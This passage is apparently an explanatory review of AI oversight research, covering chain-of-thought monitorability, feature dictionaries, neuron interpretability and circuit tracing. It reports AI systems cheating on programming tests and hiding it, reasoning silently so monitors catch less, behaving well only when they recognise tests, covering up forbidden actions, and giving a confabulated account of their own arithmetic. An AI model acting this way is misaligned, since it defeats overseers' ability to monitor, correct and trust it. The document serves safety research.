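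Pachocki answered part of this in his reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, decided the architecture was "less bad than I assumed". Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and stressed that monitors that see both actions and reasoning still worked reliably. He and Pachocki both said they were worried about the trend.

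The two sides had once agreed on much. Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Pachocki and Korbak all co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the position paper asked developers to evaluate and report exactly what was now in dispute. OpenAI did report it in considerable detail, and critics drew much of their evidence from what the company published.

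The cause is still disputed. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general ability should have let it solve problems of five to nine minutes silently, not thirty, and concludes that something else must have changed, perhaps the architecture, the training data or some indirect pressure on the chains of thought. Pachocki has written that models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. The estimate extrapolates from a few earlier models, so it can't rule out OpenAI's explanation. As the post says, that explanation is the more worrying one, because a company can reverse a training mistake but is unlikely to make its models less intelligent.

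To justify releasing Astra anyway, OpenAI relied on tests in which the model broke safety rules less often than Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of this evidence came from reading the chain of thought, which had become less informative. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found little misbehaviour in its own tests, but it was not very reassured because testing time was short and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. These problems are reason to be less confident that Astra is well behaved, though they don't show that it misbehaves.

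Others questioned whether chains of thought deserved so much attention. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the technique a "fundamentally unsound basis for safety" because it was bound to fail eventually. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that this was no reason to break something useful before a replacement existed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wasn't too worried about Astra's reported depth, still regarded the chain of thought as the best current tool for safety. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that tools for reading a network's internals would be as useful as chains of thought within a year. Greenblatt doubted that, and thought that if it did happen, it would most likely be because chains of thought had lost nearly all their value.

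### Training for monitorability

Developers usually avoid training on the content of a chain of thought, because a model penalised whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the model for chains that carry more information about the output that follows. This should avoid the problem because it uses neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for good and bad behaviour.

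For each prompt *x*, the model writes several chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output, *o*. The reward for chain *i* is:

log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log [average over all *n* chains of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ)]

divided by the length of the output. The first term measures how probable the output is after its own chain, and the second how probable it would be after a typical chain for the same prompt. Suppose there are four chains, and an output one token long has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the output were equally probable after every chain, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote would not help anyone to predict what it did.

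A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage that, the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain, so that the words keep roughly their earlier meaning. It also focuses on improving the least informative chains rather than those that are already good.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to write shorter chains of thought. They graded the chains for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scale devised by Emmons and colleagues. On difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the saving in length. It recovered 42 per cent of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24 per cent on competition mathematics, neither of which the model had trained on.

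They also repaired a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding longer chains of thought alone brought the share caught to just 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the improvement.

In a hint test, a chain that gives a false argument for C and then states C could earn a high reward without mentioning the hint, because it predicts the answer very well. Anwar and colleagues report that their gains came with more faithful reasoning, so this may not happen much in practice. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra. When OpenAI only instructed Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, the monitor caught no more of its cheating than before. Training may succeed where the instruction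 failed, but nobody has published a test of this.

### What developers could disclose

Outsiders could not settle the argument about Astra because they had neither its raw chains of thought nor its design. Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things regularly:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the text;
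- how well it scores on tests of faithfulness;
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system;
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone.

Davies and Bearman chose these five from 21 candidates, partly for how informative they are and partly for how easily a developer could provide them. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company had reported all five, but each was reported by at least one. The companies mostly use their own private tests, which makes it hard to compare their models or repeat the results. They therefore recommend a further audit by evaluators working inside the companies or an independent body.

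Access matters most, since nobody can verify the other four items without the text. For example, AISI planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cybersecurity tests, but up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated attacks.

Disclosure is already partly a legal matter in Europe. According to Constantin, the information that the position paper requests is filed with the AI Office under the EU's code of practice. Winter (2026) argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

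But reporting a decline does not stop it. Davies and Bearman hoped that publicity would give companies a reason to keep their models monitorable, but they concede that OpenAI published Astra's poor results and released the model anyway. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit", which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

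## Feature dictionaries: naming the parts of a network

If models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will have to learn more from activations. A probe can detect only a property that someone has already thought to look for. A more ambitious plan is to list everything a network represents, name each item, and read any activation as a short combination of named items. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope as reading a neural network "the way we read a computer program".

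Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind put much of their effort into versions of this plan and have since turned to more immediate goals. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have argued that the parts were readable all along.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The obvious parts to name are the neurons, the units inside each MLP. An MLP takes the activation at one position in the text, uses it to compute one number for each neuron, and turns those numbers into an update to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron's share of the update is a fixed list of numbers multiplied by how active the neuron is.

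To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many texts or images through the network and collect the ones that activate the neuron most. If they all involve bridges, the neuron seems to respond to bridges. But often the examples seem to have nothing in common, in which case researchers call the neuron polysemantic. One well-known polysemantic neuron, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

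Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls two surveys from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

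The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions. A space with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. The overlaps cause some interference, which the network can tolerate because only a few concepts apply to any one piece of text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is only one possible cause of it.

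A small invented network shows how they can come apart. It has three neurons, which take these values:

| What the text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cars | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | −1 |

Every neuron responds to both subjects, so all three are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, and a simple weighted sum of the neurons' values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ recovers each concept without interference from the other:

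cats = (2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃) / 9

cars = (2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 2*x*₃) / 9

For the text about both, each formula gives exactly 1. The network has room for a third concept at right angles to these two. Superposition begins with a fourth concept, which has to overlap with at least one of the others. If the network instead stored dogs as (3, 0, 0), which overlaps with cats, a text about dogs would produce a reading of 0.67 for cats.

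### The sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a set of them, called a dictionary, from a large collection of activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as:

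*f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

Training sets the weights *W* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The function *g* traditionally replaces negative numbers with zero, so that most features can be completely off. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, in proportion to their strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

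The list *f* is much longer than *x*, so the autoencoder could easily copy the activation in some useless way. The training loss discourages this by charging for every feature in use:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of features above zero)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Some versions penalize the total strength of the features instead.

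Suppose λ is 0.1 and the text is about cats, so the three neurons have the values (2, 2, 1). A dictionary with one entry for cats and one for cars rebuilds the activation perfectly with a single feature, so its loss is 0.1. A dictionary that lists the three neurons separately is just as accurate but uses three features, so its loss is 0.3. Over many texts, training should therefore favour the cat and car directions, even though the autoencoder is trained without labels for cats or cars.

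The best-known dictionary came from Anthropic in May 2024. Its researchers trained autoencoders on the activations at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had about 34 million features. One feature was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active when the model saw a picture of the bridge, though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. For a day the public could talk to a version that brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject.

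This was good evidence that the direction was related to the bridge, but weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because the network never reaches such values by itself. The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

### How a feature gets its name

Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model some passages and ask what makes the feature active. In the procedure that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, the labelling model is given the passages with the strongest activity, some with weaker activity and some random ones with none. To test the description, researchers have a model use it to estimate how active the feature is on new passages. The score is the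 rank correlation between the estimates and the real values, which is 1 if the estimates put the passages in exactly the right order and around 0 if they are random.

A high score means the name predicts when the feature is active on text like the test passages. It doesn't measure what the network uses the feature for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1, whose neurons researchers have named in much the same way. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers only the text that activates it and does not mention John.

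Names can also depend on quirks of the data. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the best was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless requests in their data included questions. Someone who had seen only that data might have named the feature "harmless request", and the name would have passed any test on the same data.

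A dictionary's average score can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which a huge number of features each detect one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable features are always active and rebuild the activation by themselves. This dictionary would have an excellent average score, so they recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active. The score would then reflect the features a reader would encounter in ordinary text.

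The labeller also needs the right concept. A dictionary might well contain a direction for one of the chess ideas that AlphaZero's games revealed, but a labelling model that lacked the concept could only offer the nearest familiar phrase, perhaps "White has the initiative". A roughly correct phrase would get a decent score, and readers might never learn that the feature meant something else.

Some explanations may not describe anything the network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that sparse autoencoders, like several other interpretability methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. Researchers who find a plausible dictionary should therefore check that an untrained network doesn't yield an equally plausible one. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists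 showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because with so many spots to compare, some would match by chance.

### Features that split or disappear

Researchers choose the size of a feature dictionary, and a larger one often splits a feature into several narrower ones. In Anthropic's 2024 work, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Ordinary dictionaries vary in the same way, since one can list just "dog" and another every breed. The number of features therefore depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the network.

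A related problem, absorption, can make a feature unreliable. Say a dictionary has a general feature for bridges, and a larger version adds one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Any text about the Golden Gate now needs both features, and the training loss includes a penalty for each active feature. If the new feature's direction absorbs the "bridge" part, the new feature is enough by itself. The general feature will then be active for every bridge except the Golden Gate, and a person who uses it to search for texts about bridges will miss those about the Golden Gate. The name "bridges" would still seem right for nearly all the examples.

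### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

The decoder almost never rebuilds an activation exactly. Suppose the invented three-neuron network stores boats as (1, −2, 2), the one remaining direction at right angles to cats and cars. Text about cats and boats then produces the activation (3, 0, 3). A dictionary that has only cats and cars gives 1 for cats and 0 for cars, so the decoder rebuilds (2, 2, 1). The remainder, (1, −2, 2), is everything the network stored about boats. The reader can see that a large part of the activation is missing, but not what it represented.

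Researchers usually measure the fit by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. A high score does not guarantee good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct dictionary. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to break into features than this artificial data, but no one has a correct dictionary for them to check against.

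Smith and colleagues measured how much information about harmful requests an autoencoder loses when it reconstructs a real model's activations. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, first on the original activations and then on the reconstructions. Using the reconstructions lowered the probe's score by less than 0.001 on the training data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds of request (a perfect score is 1). Overseers most need help with unfamiliar text, and an autoencoder that seems to lose almost nothing on familiar text can lose more of the relevant information there.

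### Google DeepMind's test

These measurements were part of a larger project by Smith and colleagues, who had no true dictionary to compare with and so tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task people already wanted done. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, because they thought readable features would have an advantage there. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation and might rely on an accidental pattern, so a probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should work better on new kinds of request.

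The training set had 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for a word count. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

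The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the final test, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes that used a single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it well and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were noticeably worse on the final test, where Smith and colleagues had expected readable features to have an advantage. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

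One task cannot show that dictionaries are useless. The comparison was also a little unfair to them, because Smith and colleagues had used dictionary features to find and remove flaws, such as the question marks, from the data the ordinary probe was trained on. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly. But other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tried to improve probes with sparse autoencoders. They found gains on individual datasets, but no way of adding autoencoders to their set of methods that consistently beat simpler methods alone. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared when they compared them with a strong enough method.

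### Two teams change course

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstructing accurately and using few active features, and concluded that this work had taught them little. They could not say how small the reconstruction error would have to be, and it showed "no signs of going away".

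Google DeepMind's researchers now recommend starting with a task whose result can prove them wrong, and trying the simplest method first. Their main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly on a set of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did no better. Google DeepMind's researchers still consider dictionaries useful when people don't know what they are looking for, as when an auditor has to discover a model's hidden goal.

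Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that dictionary features had become valuable for investigating worrying transcripts, but that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, many of them about syntax. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message and train the autoencoder on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. That might mean that the network had registered the mistake, or only that the puzzle resembled ones that assistants often get wrong. A model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a message 77 per cent of the time. However, they were worse for telling one message from nine others,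 succeeding 74 per cent of the time compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of aim in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

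Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than any single failed experiment. Models have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI had found much the same with Astra. This makes reading activations more important but also leaves less time, and a full list of the network's parts may not be ready soon enough.

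### The case for going back to neurons

Both teams had assumed that neurons were unreadable, so the list would need a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues found a flaw in the evidence for this. Earlier comparisons had often looked at the MLP's output, which mixes all the neurons' contributions together, instead of the neurons themselves. When Llama 3.1 had to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The parents", explanations built from neurons needed about a hundredth as many parts as those built from the mixed output. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, the researchers could reproduce the model's choices almost perfectly using about 200 neurons and holding all the others at their average values, and dictionary features did no better.

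In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Goodfire, November 10, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested neurons more broadly. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the weaker activity? | Set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' values to zero at each step | Loss, the error in predicting text, rises by 2.9% |
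| Does a description predict when a neuron is active? | A second model uses it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Does it predict how active the neuron is? | Switch the neuron off, then put back values guessed from the description | The guesses undo 73% of the damage that the test could repair |

The last result applies only where a neuron is strongly active. In another test, an agent used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use it. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than their other roles.

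Random text makes the test easy, however. One of Goodfire's neurons responds mainly to Colorado, and a description that said only "American places" would probably separate its passages from random text well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The first result is an average over a lot of ordinary text, so the weak activity could still matter greatly in rare cases.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, draws a bolder conclusion. Based on preliminary checks of another Qwen model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main job, another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A neuron has two poles because its value can be positive or negative. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

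According to the essay, researchers mistook something more ordinary for superposition. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones too. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

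Cammarata also revisits the image network that first suggested superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are in versions that have the same size and training data and a modernised architecture.

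Findings by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic partly support this. They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But a model's knowledge of a fact was usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. So even if each neuron is readable, there may be no single neuron for the thing an overseer cares about.

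### What would decide between the two views

Some researchers still defend the idea of superposition. Turner and colleagues, writing at Anthropic in August, treat it as a basic feature of language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the faults of an old architecture, but someone would have to test that.

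Goodfire's sparsity result does not decide between the two views, because a network in superposition would also have to keep interference weak enough to ignore. The views differ more clearly on what happens when a network runs short of neurons. Under superposition, the network should put unrelated concepts together wherever they interfere least. Cammarata predicts that its neurons will cover broader concepts, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. Cammarata reports seeing this in image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Other researchers could repeat the experiment with language models and ask people who don't know the hypothesis to judge which concepts are related. Otherwise the test would be too easy to pass, since a clever interpreter can connect almost any two ideas. Following neurons throughout training would also help. If a neuron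 suddenly began responding to a second concept very different from its first, that would be evidence against gradual branching.

Two replies to Goodfire propose further tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Interpretability should help most with unexpected behaviour, and an overseer may learn little more from a description that works on ordinary text than from the prompt itself.

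inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own model looked less sparse when inneratom-ai counted the one expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left alone. It then kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent figure next.

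These numbers matter even if Cammarata is right about what neurons mean. If each of the 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processed a single token would be nearly three million words long. Like the bank's printout of 50,000 causes, the account might be complete and still be useless to a reader.

Neurons also have to pass the kind of test that dictionaries failed. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and found that they generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These results are roughly the same as those of learned dictionaries, but neurons take less work to use because nobody has to train a dictionary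 first.

Even a perfect set of names would not explain the connections between the parts. Turner and colleagues point out that two readable features can be strongly connected in a network's weights even if they are never active together, because so many features communicate through the same residual stream. Someone who read the weights like a program would mistake such a connection for a working part. Researchers can avoid that mistake by following one computation and checking which parts affected the answer.

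## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method called the attribution graph, which follows one computation from the prompt to the next token. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and one of their prompts was a sum. They also asked the model how it had done the sum, so its explanation can be compared with separate evidence of how it did it.

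### Tracing one computation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graph. The first step is to train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding an activation. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has up to 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose parts people can often name.

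The replacement is a rough copy. In a test on a smaller model, the best version chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention weights. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

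An arrow in the graph shows how much one feature contributes to another:

influence of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × weight of the connection from *s* to *t*

Because the attention weights are fixed, the influences on a feature add up, and their total determines how active it is. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain, so people group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

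The diagram describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) test such hypotheses by changing features in the original. When they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a Texas step, although the diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Long chains of arrows are harder to confirm, because an indirect effect in the diagram may not exist in the original.

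### 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the researchers worked out what each feature responds to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
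- The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Combining the estimate of 92 with the last digit of 5 gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, since the estimate is wrong and many numbers end in 5. The estimate only has to be within about five of the correct answer. The graph has no step for carrying a one, because the estimate already determines whether the answer is in the eighties or the nineties.

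Haiku uses some of the same parts in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

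They also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to the schoolbook method.

Claude's reply is legible, and carrying correctly gives 95, but the reply is a confabulated account of how Claude added the numbers, apart from the memorised fact about 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. Training on sums strengthened whatever internal process produced the right digits, while training on explanations taught the model to describe carrying, as people do when asked how they added two numbers. Neither kind of training compared the explanation with the process. Later training on human preferences would probably have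 favoured the schoolbook answer too, since it is clear and the arithmetic is correct.

A user who asks "how did you get that?" will usually take Haiku's reply as a description of what happened, even if Haiku took the question as a request to justify the answer. The user couldn't tell from the wording that the reply was meant as a justification.

Few computations are as easy to trace as this one. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Besides the gaps marked by error nodes, the graphs leave out why attention heads move information from one place to another. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where the heads attended, and the graph didn't show it. According to Neuronpedia,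 a site that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, so other people can look for cases where it fails.

### Counting along a curve

The addition method is unusual, but its parts are familiar, since people also estimate and memorise. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger process in the same model, which Haiku uses to decide when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. A person can see how much room is left, but Haiku receives tokens that aren't labelled with their length. It has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

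Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve (a one-dimensional manifold), almost all of it within six dimensions of the activation space. An activation's position along the curve gives the count. If the model used a straight line, it would need either very large activations for high counts or positions so close together that it would confuse neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps them apart without taking up much space.

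The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which has a curve of its own. An attention head rotates one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simplified version, the curves are circles, with a count of *i* at an angle of *i* degrees and a width of *k* at *k* degrees. A head that rotates the count by 5 degrees then gives the pair a score of:

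cos(*k* − *i* − 5)

The attention head's score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 140 characters wide. If the model stored the line width and the current character count as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the result would have no such peak. The real curves have more bends. Haiku also uses several heads with different offsets, because one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Later in the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

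To check this, the researchers took a line with 42 of its 50 characters filled, where the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. They replaced the part of the activation that held the count with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model started a new line. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads and disrupted the prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

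A person can understand all this with some geometry, but finding it took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They made more progress with dictionary features, finding ten that each cover a range of counts. That description was true but needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax", and the curve simplified it. They could draw the curve only because they knew the hidden quantity was a number of characters. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in open models on four other tasks, including tracking how deeply brackets are nested. They found neat curves where the model could compute the quantity from the token itself, and more complicated or incoherent shapes where it had to combine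 information from different positions or extract meaning.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Haiku had never needed to describe its arithmetic accurately, so its failure doesn't show that models can't report anything about their activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether they can by putting something in the activations and asking about it. The technique, called concept injection, has four steps:

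1. Record a model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for many other words. The difference is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the vector to the residual stream during the question and the reply, or add nothing.

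A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise, it could have written something about bread and inferred the thought from its own text. At the most effective layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. The commercial models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

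To check whether adding a vector simply makes a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. It also still reported detecting a thought on 18 per cent of trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not claiming detection just so that it could talk about bread. The explanation in step 2 seems to matter a great deal. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without that explanation, it said yes more often with an injection than without, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

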